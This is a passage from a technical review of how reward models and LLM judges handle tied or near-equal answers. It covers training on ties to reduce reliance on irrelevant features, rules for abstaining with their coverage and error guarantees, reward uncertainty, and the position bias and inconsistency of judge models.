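With $v=5$, this is 0.64 for 10% ties, 0.32 for 30% and 0.17 for 50%. The measured reductions followed this curve. Another simulation used near-ties, which also differed slightly on the relevant features. The weights on the irrelevant features still fell about as much as predicted.

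A third simulation reversed the irrelevant features after training. Accuracy on the reversed data stayed slightly below chance as the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs. This is surprising because the labels followed Bradley-Terry and depended only on the relevant features, so unlimited data should remove the irrelevant weights. The simulation capped the overall size of the weights, which may partly explain the result.

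In the neural network experiment, a fixed random network mixed the relevant and irrelevant features, so the trained network did not receive them as separate inputs. Without ties, its accuracy stayed at about 25% when the irrelevant correlations were reversed, even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy on reversed data rose to about 70%, and accuracy on ordinary data stayed about the same. The benefit was small with few training pairs and grew as more were added.

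In these data, one irrelevant feature tracked quality with much less noise than any of the relevant ones, so a network that relied on it would make better predictions on the training distribution. This resembles some real cases, since length is easier to measure than correctness, but such a strong correlation makes the failure more severe than a weaker one would.

### Hotels with misleading details

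In the language model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had to recommend one of two hotels to a user based on synthetic descriptions. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as the street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on value but correlated with it almost perfectly in training.

The main runs used 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the training set. Each tie was a pair of hotels of nearly equal value, labeled at random. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the best possible irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In "non-informative" ties, the irrelevant details still followed the small difference in value. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

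| Training data | Same correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Mixture, 25% of ties informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Mixture, 10% of ties informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| Non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

Informative ties raised accuracy on reversed data by 22.5 percentage points with no loss on ordinary data. Non-informative ties produced over half of that gain, and almost all of the gain when the correlations were removed. Some of this improvement might come from training on more pairs, since the ties were added to the full set of ordinary pairs. But the extra pairs cannot explain why informative ties did better than the same number of non-informative ones.

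In a separate set of runs with five random seeds, Moya and colleagues varied the share of ties. Accuracy on reversed data was 64.1% without ties, about 75.5% with 10% ties and 86.4% with 50%. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit from a small share of ties.

Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to plain DPO made translation worse. In each tied pair, they labeled the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner, and the two translations did not necessarily differ much in irrelevant features. They also did not test the models under changed correlations, the condition in which the hotel ties helped most.

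The hotel results are good evidence that the mechanism works in a language model, but weak evidence about how much it would help in practice. The experiment used one small model, and its designers decided which details were irrelevant, including the age of the building, which a real traveler might well care about. Moya and colleagues call tests on natural preference data an important next step.

### Choosing the most useful ties

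Some ties help more than others. *Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 paper by an overlapping team, develops two ways to choose which ties to train on. Both train a model on ordinary pairs alone, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the chosen ties.

The scores depend on how strongly each tie would change the model. On average, a tie with balanced labels acts like the half labels described earlier, so it changes the model more when the reward gap between the two answers is larger, and not at all when the model already scores them equally.

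The first method estimates each tie's influence, which is how much adding the tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on irrelevant features after the other weights readjust. In linear simulations, the estimates had an error of 4.2% and correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties, including some that increased the reliance. For a neural network, the method needs a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss, both of which take a lot of computation.

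The second method picks the ties with the largest reward gaps, in either direction, which requires only running the model on each answer. The paper proves that this is the best choice on average among methods that use only the gaps, if the irrelevant differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in ordinary pairs. In the experiments, the method did about as well as the influence method, and better on one task.

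The table compares ties chosen by reward gap with ties chosen at random. In each row, the ties chosen by reward gap were fewer but gave about the same or better accuracy on reversed data.

| Task | Ties chosen by reward gap | Ties chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Linear simulation | 100 | About 300 |
| Neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Safe answers with added emojis | 500 | 750 |

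In the emoji task, the safer of two answers always won. It usually contained more emojis than the other answer in training and fewer in the reversed test. With 500 ties, choosing them by reward gap gave 68.4% accuracy on this task, compared with 59.3% for choosing them at random. On a new version of the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

Using a third to two-thirds as many ties does not reduce the total work by the same proportion, because the developer has to train a model before choosing which ties to use. Selecting ties makes more sense if the pool is very large or if the developer wants to reuse the chosen ties in many training runs.

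The candidate ties in these experiments were also unusually reliable. The researchers made each one by pairing a winning answer with a copy that differed only in irrelevant details, such as having its emojis removed. A large reward gap on such a pair is almost certainly a mistake by the model. If the ties came from human raters, a large gap could instead mean that the raters had missed a real difference in quality, and choosing pairs by reward gap would select these rating errors.

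### Who decides that two answers are equal?

Moya and colleagues suggest three sources of ties. If the developer knows which feature is irrelevant, they can change it directly. If they only suspect certain features, such as style or verbosity, they can rewrite answers to vary each one while keeping the content. If they don't know which features are irrelevant, they can pair answers to different prompts, which may differ in many irrelevant ways at once. Developers could also use the pairs that raters have declared tied, which many developers currently discard.

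All of these sources require someone to judge that the answers are equally good. In a forum discussion, one commenter said that changing the dataset to weaken a correlation seemed a little like cheating, and asked about a harder case, in which a model learns to produce answers that look good to a fallible judge. The researchers replied that training on pairs that are equally good, but differ in how good they look, would reduce the weight on looking good. They conceded that such pairs may be hard to find and that tie training does not help find them. The method is meant for models that learn the wrong thing from correct labels, and it does not fix labeling errors.

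The commenter then proposed a more realistic version, in which ordinary labels come from quick judgments and ties come from slower, more careful ones that are still imperfect. The researchers agreed that ties could then reduce the weight the model gives to features that impress only a quick judge, but could not make the model better than the careful judge. The commenter thought this might make sense but wanted to see a real test.

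In the earlier example, suppose the judge who approves the ties is slightly biased towards length and treats one extra unit of length as worth 0.1 units of quality. The longer answer in each approved tie is then slightly worse. With the same ordinary pairs, these ties reduce the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.11, rather than to 0.06 as before. If the judge treats a unit of length as worth 0.2 units of quality, the weight rises to 0.16. Training on ties pulls the model towards the judge's own trade-off between length and quality, so it helps only if the judge is less biased than the model would otherwise be.

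Incomparable answers cause a similar problem. If one answer is kinder and the other more candid, balanced labels teach the model that the extra kindness is worth exactly as much as the extra candor. Pairs made by changing only one irrelevant detail avoid this.

The researchers gave two reasons for labeling near-ties randomly rather than having a careful judge pick the slightly better answer. The closer the two answers are, the less the choice between them indicates about their quality. The choice also becomes more vulnerable to bias, because a judge who sees almost no difference in quality is easily swayed by length or style. If this happens often, the labels will favor the irrelevant feature and make the problem worse.

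Another alternative is to collect pairs in which the irrelevant feature favors the worse answer, such as a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one. Each of these pairs reduces the weight on the irrelevant feature more than a tie does, but too many can make the model penalize long answers, whereas ties stop having an effect once the weight reaches zero. The developer also has to know which feature to reverse. Ties can reduce the weight on features nobody has identified, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them.

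## Rules for abstaining: thresholds, costs and coverage

Whatever labels a comparator learned from, its user still has to decide which of its verdicts to act on. One approach puts a price on each outcome. Suppose that naming the wrong winner costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$, perhaps because a human then has to judge the pair. If the likelier winner has probability $p$, naming it costs $1-p$ on average, so abstaining is cheaper when

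$$p < 1-c$$

This is Chow's rule. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of an abstention cost to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

Under Bradley-Terry, $p=\sigma(|d|)$, and the rule becomes a threshold on the reward gap:

$$|d| < \ln\frac{1-c}{c}$$

For $c=0.3$ the threshold is 0.85, the same as in the 70% rule described earlier. For $c=0.1$ it is 2.20. If $c$ is 0.5 or more, abstaining is never better than guessing, because even a coin flip is right half the time.

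The rule treats all errors as equally bad, although choosing the worse of two nearly equal options does little harm. The user must also decide whether naming a winner in a tied pair counts as an error. In the earlier Rao-Kupper example with a gap of 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and 25% of judgments are ties. If naming a winner in a tied pair is an error, A is the wrong answer 29% of the time, and with $c=0.1$ the user should abstain. If it isn't, A is wrong only 4% of the time, and the user should name A.

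### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a comparator with an abstention rule performs. Coverage is the share of pairs on which it names a winner, and selective risk is its error rate on those pairs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if larger gaps mean fewer errors.

As an illustration, suppose that a comparator's probabilities are accurate and its gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 4.

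| Cost of abstaining | Smallest gap accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 16.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 79% | 10.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 65% | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 45% | 4.8% |

At a cost of 0.3, abstaining on the close pairs reduces the average cost per pair from 0.169 to 0.148.

A user can set the threshold by choosing the cost of abstaining, the coverage or the selective risk. If the probabilities are accurate, each choice picks a point on the same curve. A cost limits the chance of error on every accepted pair, while a limit on selective risk applies only to the average over accepted pairs, so low error on easy pairs can offset high error on hard ones. In this example, a user who tolerates a selective risk of 10% would accept gaps down to 0.97, where the comparator is wrong 27% of the time.

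The rules also differ in how much they depend on accurate probabilities. If a comparator's gaps are all twice as large as they should be, a gap of 0.85 means a 60% chance of winning instead of 70%, and Chow's rule accepts too many pairs. The order of the gaps is still correct, so a user who wants 80% coverage can still reject the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Controlling the selective risk takes labeled pairs, because measuring how often the comparator is wrong requires labels.

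### Three ways to get a third output

The easiest method is to take a comparator trained on binary labels and have it abstain when the gap is below a threshold. The developer needs no tie labels, only some held-out labeled pairs to check whether, for example, verdicts assigned a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time.

A ternary classifier, such as the ones built from DPO variants, can predict a tie, but the user still needs a rule for when it should abstain. A 90% probability of a tie is a confident prediction, so the rule is needed for uncertain cases, such as when the classifier gives each outcome a probability of about a third.

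The developer can also train a selector, a second model that predicts whether the comparator's verdict is right. A selector can use information the gap leaves out, such as the topic of the prompt. It has to learn from pairs the comparator did not train on, since a comparator makes fewer errors on its own training pairs than on new ones.

| Method | Training labels | Held-out pairs | Main weakness |
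|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the gap | Binary | Labeled, to check the probabilities | Confuses equal options with hard ones |
| Ternary classifier | Wins and ties | Labeled, including ties | Still needs a rule for abstaining |
| Separate selector | The comparator's right and wrong verdicts on new pairs | A further labeled set for the threshold | Uses the most labels |

### A small gap is not the same as low confidence

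Suppose a reward model gives two answers rewards of 1.0 and 1.05, each accurate to within 0.1. These estimates are precise enough to show that the answers are nearly equal. In another pair the rewards are 3 and 1, but each is accurate only to within 2, so either answer could be the better one despite the large estimated gap. A threshold of 0.85 on the gap rejects the first pair and accepts the second, even though the second gap is much less certain.

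If two answers are known to be nearly equal, the user can take either, and a human review would waste money. If the gap between them is uncertain, a review or more training data could settle the question.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more knowledge would not remove. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model accounts for randomness in the labels through $\sigma(d)$, but it outputs a single reward for each answer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the model doesn't indicate how uncertain that reward is.

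A common remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained from different random starting points. Where the models disagree, the training data probably did not determine the reward. This uncertainty should make the comparator more cautious. A gap of exactly 2 gives A an 88% chance of winning. If the true gap is uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean 2 and standard deviation 2, A's average chance is only about 77%. Under Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2, the comparator names A in the first case and abstains in the second.

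Given a range of plausible gaps, a user can distinguish a tie from a lack of information. If the whole range lies within the tie threshold, the options are effectively equal. If the whole range lies beyond the threshold on one side, one option is better. In all other cases, there is too little information to decide.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses a simpler test. It computes a range for each answer's reward and counts a verdict as confident if the two ranges do not overlap. This test counts the verdicts on both pairs above as not confident, so it cannot distinguish answers known to be equally good from answers whose ranking is unknown.

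Separate ranges can also exaggerate uncertainty. Suppose that three models give A rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and give B rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A leads by exactly 1 in all three, but the ranges for A and B overlap. Bradley-Terry training does not penalize adding the same amount to both rewards, so such shifts arise easily. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem in its ensembles with a penalty that keeps rewards near zero. Measuring how much the gap varies across models would avoid it.

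The comparison covered four methods:

- an ensemble of small output networks on top of one shared language model
- an ensemble in which each member also adapts the language model's own layers
- a DPO policy run several times with random parts of its final layer switched off
- a single output layer with a formula for how well the training data determine its weights

The researchers trained these on three preference datasets, using language models of up to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. Their score rewards confidence in correct verdicts and penalizes it in wrong ones. The single output layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained on preference data. Gains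 diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The tests had no tied pairs, so they measure how well these methods flag likely errors, but not whether they recognize equal answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests whether a model's predictions are more accurate where it is more certain. In one comparison, its method reduced the average reward error on the most confident half of the samples from 0.052 to 0.016. For a comparator, the size of this error matters less than the sign of the gap between two answers' rewards. Whether an error reverses that sign depends on how large the gap is, as well as on the error itself.

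### Ranking with a cost for abstaining

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, also charge a fixed cost $c$ for each abstention, but they do not use Chow's rule to decide when to abstain. Their comparator abstains when the two inputs are close together, whatever their scores. If $x$ and $x'$ are the lists of numbers that describe the two options, the loss is

$$\begin{cases} c & \text{if } \|x-x'\| \le \gamma \\ 1 & \text{if } \|x-x'\| > \gamma \text{ and the order is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

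Minimizing the number of wrongly ordered pairs directly is too hard, so developers minimize a smoother substitute, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, and hope that a low substitute loss means few wrongly ordered pairs. Mao and colleagues show that this hope can fail for scoring functions that cannot change abruptly, including linear functions and neural networks with bounded weights. Such functions give almost the same score to two inputs that are close enough together, so ordering them wrongly barely changes the substitute loss but still counts as a full error. Without abstention, any general bound on the extra error rate that depends only on the extra substitute loss is at least 100%, and therefore useless.

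Abstaining on close inputs makes a useful bound possible. For a linear scoring function whose weights have size at most $W$, trained with the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-\text{gap})$, the bound is

$$\text{extra abstention loss} \le \frac{\text{extra hinge loss}}{\min(W\gamma,\,1)}$$

apart from correction terms for the limits of the model class. "Extra" means above the lowest value that any function in the class can reach. With $W=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, coming within 0.01 of the lowest hinge loss guarantees an abstention loss within 0.1 of the lowest. The bound grows weaker as $\gamma$ shrinks. Mao and colleagues prove similar bounds for two other losses and for neural networks with one hidden layer.

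Their experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten numbered classes. A network learned to rank pairs of images by class number, and the table shows its average loss on 10,000 test pairs.

| Cost of abstaining | No abstention | $\gamma=0.7$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.33% | 8.25% | 8.54% |
| 0.3 | 8.33% | 9.73% | 20.41% |
| 0.5 | 8.33% | 11.20% | 32.28% |

Abstaining helped in only one cell, and by less than the variation between runs. An abstention that costs 0.1 reduces expected loss only if the chance of error is above 10%. At $\gamma=0.7$, the comparator abstained on about 7% of pairs and would have been wrong on about 11% of them. At $\gamma=0.9$, it abstained on about 59% of pairs and would have been wrong on less than 10% of them. Chow's rule therefore predicts the small gain at $\gamma=0.7$ and the small loss at $\gamma=0.9$.

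Distance between images was therefore a weak guide to errors. It could be an even weaker guide for text, because two answers to an arithmetic problem may differ by one digit, and a good comparator can still pick the right one with high confidence. The theorem identifies pairs for which training has no guarantee, but this doesn't mean that a comparator should always abstain on them.

### A fixed budget of abstentions

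A cost is hard to set when nobody knows how an hour of expert time compares with a wrong ranking, but a company may know exactly how many pairs its experts can review. Ferrara and colleagues start from such a budget. They take an existing ranking model and ask which pairs it should hand over to minimize its selective risk while keeping coverage at or above a target.

The best rule, provably, is to rank pairs by their true chance of error and abstain on those with the highest chance until the abstention budget runs out. If several pairs have the same chance of error at the cut-off, the rule picks among them at random. This is Chow's rule with the threshold set by the budget. A separate selector can therefore help only if it estimates the chance of error better than the comparator's own probabilities do.

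In their setting a tie is a correct answer, not an abstention. The model can predict a win for either option or a tie, and if it predicts the likeliest outcome, its chance of error is

$$1-\max\{P(A \text{ wins}),\,P(\text{tie}),\,P(B \text{ wins})\}$$

When a pair is almost certainly tied, calling it a tie is unlikely to be wrong, so the model declares a tie and saves its limited number of abstentions for pairs it cannot judge.

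The practical method, BALToR, converts the model's scores into three probabilities using either Rao-Kupper's formulas or a similar model with normally distributed noise. It then estimates the chance of error on each pair in a calibration set and finds the cut-off that leaves the target share of pairs below it. Finding the cut-off needs no labels. Setting the tie threshold does require data with ties. Ferrara and colleagues set it from the overall share of ties, which understates how often truly equal options tie.

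They tested it on four collections of search results, where a pair of documents counts as tied if both have the same relevance grade. For target coverages from 99% down to 70%, actual coverage was within about 0.2 percentage points of the target. Accuracy on the accepted pairs rose as coverage fell, whereas random abstention left it unchanged. The share of ties among accepted pairs ranged from about 45% to 72% across the collections but stayed nearly constant as coverage fell, so abstention did not simply remove the ties.

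Abstaining when the largest probability was low worked well, as did abstaining when the two largest were close. Abstaining when entropy, a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are, was high did worse than abstaining at random on all four collections when the probabilities came from the Rao-Kupper formulas. With two outcomes, entropy and the largest probability rank pairs by uncertainty in the same order, but with three the order can reverse. Probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% have a higher entropy than 55%, 45% and 0%, although the most likely outcome is wrong 30% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second.

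A budget does not limit the remaining error rate. If the pairs become harder, the model does not abstain more often unless someone resets the cut-off. The method also assumes that the human reviewers always judge correctly, a limitation that Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge.

### Guarantees on the error rate

The remaining option is to fix the selective risk and accept whatever coverage results. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, do this for language models that judge pairs of answers. With a target error rate of 10%, their method works as follows:

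1. Collect calibration pairs with human verdicts.
2. Show the judge each pair in both orders and average its two probabilities for the same answer. If an answer gets 95% when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%.
3. Compute the entropy of this average, which is highest at 50%.
4. For each possible entropy threshold, go through the pairs at or below it, adding 0.9 for every error and subtracting 0.1 for every correct verdict.
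5. Keep the largest threshold with a total of −1 or lower. If there is none, abstain on every pair.
6. Name a winner in a new pair only if its entropy is at or below the threshold.

With 100 accepted calibration pairs, the test allows nine errors. Badshah and colleagues claim that the error rate on accepted new pairs is then at most 10% on average, however good or bad the judge is. The claim assumes that the new pairs are exchangeable with the calibration pairs, meaning roughly that both come from the same source.

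This guarantee does not hold as stated. If a judge is wrong on 11% of pairs regardless of its entropy, its ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be correct 31% of the time, which is enough to pass the test. Its error rate on accepted new pairs is still 11% at any threshold. The proof wrongly treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs after the threshold is known, although only the calibration pairs influenced the threshold.

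The error may matter little when the entropy is informative and the calibration set is large. Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 pairs from each of several benchmarks and randomly split them in half 1,000 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. These are the averages for human preferences on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Error rate without abstaining | Coverage with SCOPE | Selective risk |
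|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 50.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 50.2% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |

On RewardBench, where the judges made fewer errors, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage at the same target. A stricter target of 5% reduced the largest judge's coverage on MT-Bench from 54% to 7%.

A simpler calibration method, which used probabilities from a single order of the responses, reached a coverage of only 10% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench. SCOPE's test is stricter than just requiring an error rate of at most 10% on the calibration pairs, so with the same uncertainty score it could not accept more pairs. Its gain in coverage must come from showing the judge both orders.

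Badshah and colleagues also removed all ties from the data, so the 10% applies only to pairs with a human winner. If a fifth of the accepted pairs in real use were ties, and naming a winner for a tie counted as an error, the overall error rate would be 28%.

A more cautious method computes an upper limit on the true error rate from the number of errors in the calibration set. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson limit, a standard formula for proportions. For 95% confidence that the error rate at one fixed threshold is below 10%, this limit allows four errors in 100 accepted pairs, while SCOPE allows nine. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Fixed-sequence testing can control this risk by checking the thresholds in a set order and stopping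 at the first failure. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier method for pairs, Cascaded Selective Evaluation, that works this way.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies a different guarantee to a rule much like a threshold on the reward gap. The judge names A if its score is above $\lambda$, B if it is below $-\lambda$, and otherwise leaves the pair to a human. The guarantee requires a loss that never increases with $\lambda$, so it can limit the share of all pairs that get a wrong verdict but not selective risk. Selective risk can increase with $\lambda$ because a higher threshold may remove a larger share of the correct verdicts than of the wrong ones. The two rates differ widely when coverage is low. If a judge names a winner in a quarter of pairs, a 10% limit on wrong verdicts among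 all pairs allows up to 40% of its verdicts to be wrong.

All of these guarantees are averages over the kinds of pairs in the calibration set. Suppose a judge's accepted verdicts are wrong 4% of the time on coding prompts and 16% on creative writing. With equal numbers of each, the selective risk is 10%, but it rises to 13.6% if four-fifths of the accepted pairs are creative writing. Salem and colleagues observed this failure on multiple-choice questions, where a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of questions. Separate thresholds for different groups prevented the violations on one of their two benchmarks for the two more accurate models, but reduced the share of questions those models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points.

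## Language models as judges when a tie is allowed

Badshah and colleagues removed the ties from their test data, but a judge in ordinary use will have to compare many near-equal answers. These judges are usually general-purpose language models that receive a question, two answers and an instruction to compare them. They have not been trained on tie labels for the task, so how often they pick no winner depends heavily on the developer's prompt.

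A developer can get a third outcome from such a judge in several ways:

- The prompt offers "tie" as an answer alongside A and B.
- The developer reads the probability that the model gives to a "no preference" token and sets a cut-off on it.
- The judge scores each answer separately, and equal scores count as a tie. Whole-number scores often coincide, while averages of many scores almost never do.
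- The judge compares the answers twice, in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the last of these as a remedy for position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

### What contradictory verdicts measure

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared three judges on a sample of 1,120 answer pairs. When the order of the answers was swapped, Llama3-8B-Instruct contradicted its first verdict 76.2% of the time, Qwen-3-4B 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 25.3%. If a developer recorded each contradiction as a tie, Llama3-8B-Instruct would produce three times as many ties as Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The difference must come from the judges, since all three compared the same answers.

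A small extension of Bradley-Terry shows how the two causes mix. Suppose that appearing first adds a bonus $b$ to an answer's reward. A then wins with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when it comes second. If the two calls are independent, the chance that the verdicts contradict each other is

$$P(\text{contradiction}) = \frac{\cosh b}{\cosh b+\cosh d}, \qquad \cosh x = \frac{e^x+e^{-x}}{2}$$

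This is exactly Davidson's model with a gap of $2d$ and $\nu=\cosh b$ (in Chen and colleagues' notation), so position bias takes the place of the tie parameter.

| Reward gap $d$ | No position bias | $b=1$ | $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61% | 79% |
| 1 | 39% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 12% |

A judge with a bias of 2 gives contradictory verdicts on a pair with a gap of 2 as often as an unbiased judge does on two equal answers.

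Developers can also set a judge's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output. In this model, the judge's verdicts are then inconsistent whenever its position bias exceeds the gap, so the bias acts as a tie threshold.

An unbiased judge in the table never contradicts itself more than half the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this limit to a panel of judges that named different winners in 55.4% of swapped pairs, a rate too high for noise alone to explain. The paper estimates that about 88% of the single-order choices made by the judge Gemma follow the first position. Llama and Qwen had rates below 50%, which either noise alone or mild position bias could produce. For instance, a rate of about 30% fits both an unbiased judge at a gap of 1.5 and a judge with a bias of 1 at a gap of 2.

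The direction of the contradictions is more informative. With noise alone, a judge is as likely to choose the first slot in both orders as the second slot in both orders. With a position bias of $b$, the ratio of first-slot to second-slot contradictions is $e^{2b}$, whatever the gap. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second for 4.2%. This ratio of 3.6 implies an average bias of roughly 0.6. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and the remaining 16.0% presumably changed between a winner and a tie.

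If the judge gives graded verdicts, the developer can separate preference from position more directly. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores each verdict from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the first slot. If $v_1$ is the verdict with a given answer in the first slot and $v_2$ is the verdict after the swap, then

$$\text{preference} = \frac{v_1-v_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position bias} = \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}$$

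Suppose a judge rates the answer in the first slot "much better" in one order and "slightly better" when the answers are swapped. The verdicts contradict each other, but the judge still favours the answer it rated "much better" by 0.5, and recording a tie would hide that preference. The formula treats all the steps between grades as equal and can be inaccurate near the ends of the scale.

If a judge's verdict changes when the order of two answers is swapped, that is some evidence that the answers are close. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), these contradictions concentrate on close pairs, where even a well-calibrated judge often produces them. But a verdict that stays the same after the swap may still reflect a preference for length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer one for overall quality 9.1 percentage points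 more often than humans did.

### Repeating the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a judge changes its verdict when it sees the same two answers again. The test used 29 tasks in ten categories, with two good answers per task. Two small OpenAI models from earlier generations compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common one.

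| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between average scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature zero | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The instability was concentrated in 15 of the 29 tasks, which had a mean flip rate of 23.6%. The other 14 averaged 2.9%, so many pairs with nearly equal scores got the same verdict almost every time.

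Yagubyan concludes that pairwise choices amplify quality differences that do not exist. The scores are weak evidence for this. They averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room on the scale for a difference that might be visible side by side. Repeated scores also had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12, a third of a 0.36 gap. The paper found no significant difference in scores, but its test was for whether one set of answers scored higher overall, so gaps in opposite directions could cancel.

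The printed prompts also accept "tie" as an answer, so the choices were not strictly forced. "Tie" was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on three tasks, including the one with the 56% flip rate, so offering a tie did not make the judge consistent about when to use it. Some flips may also reflect position bias, since the order of the answers varied at random between trials. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the first position, but this result is hard to interpret because the paper uses "A" for the first answer shown in one place and for GPT-4o-mini's own answer in another.

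A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time on average, and a majority of 11 trials matched the 50-trial majority 95% of the time. Voting removes random variation but preserves any bias that all the trials share.

### What tied votes consist of

Voting itself also produces ties. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) took votes of four calls, one for each combination of two prompt wordings and two answer orders. The 40 pairs came from benchmarks with a known correct choice, so every tied vote was a failure to find the better answer.

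Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero made Qwen3.6-27B's individual calls much more consistent, but it doubled the share of two-against-two votes, from 19.1% to 38.8%. For Gemma4-31B, the share barely rose, from 6.9% to 7.8%. Across five collections of votes, Qwen produced 929 such ties at temperature zero. In 905 of them, all four calls chose whichever answer came first, so these ties reflect a preference for a position rather than divided opinion about the answers.

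Feng and colleagues measured the judge's margin at temperature 1, meaning how much more often it chose the correct answer than the wrong one. When the margin was within 0.25 of zero, lowering the temperature raised Qwen's tie rate by an average of 36.8 percentage points. When the margin was larger and favored the correct answer, the rise was 0.7 points. The threshold account predicts this difference because a position bias can only overturn a preference that is weaker than the bias. A tied vote from Qwen is therefore some evidence that the judge finds the pair close, but how close depends on the size of the bias.

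Other changes to the setup can affect the tie rate. In a comparison of prompts on 152 pairs, replacing reworded instructions with worked examples raised Qwen's share of tied votes from 27.9% to 36.9%, and its votes also depended more on order.

The treatment of tied votes can change an experiment's conclusion. Cooling lowered Qwen's accuracy over all votes by an estimated 1.9 points if ties count as abstentions, but raised it by 8.0 points if a coin flip settles them. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point difference between them is (interval 1.7 to 18.0). Cooling also cut wrong verdicts by 12.8 points. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, the extra ties are worth accepting if an abstention is less than about 0.87 times as bad as an error, though the data firmly support this only for ratios below 0.165.

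### Too few ties and too many

An explicit tie option avoids these side effects of swapping and voting, but its use depends on the wording of the prompt. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favor answers with citations. The usual remedy is to tell the judge to ignore such features. The researchers tested what this does to ties on three kinds of pairs, built mainly from questions that require facts from several documents:

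- **Equivalent pairs** have the same content, but one answer also displays citations.
- **Soft pairs** share the same final answer and main evidence, but the answer without citations is slightly more specific.
- **Moderate pairs** share the same correct final answer, but the answer with citations omits or weakens a necessary step of support.

Two people labeled the soft and moderate pairs. At least one of them declared a tie on 96 of the 100 soft pairs. Both preferred the more complete answer on 91 of the 100 moderate pairs, and they declared a tie on the other nine. The table shows how often each judge declared a tie on soft and moderate pairs under five increasingly strict prompts.

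| Instruction (soft / moderate) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 32.2 / 0.0% | 51.5 / 0.0% | 70.0 / 0.5% |
| Don't favor an answer just for looking cited | 78.5 / 0.0% | 80.5 / 2.5% | 97.5 / 3.0% |
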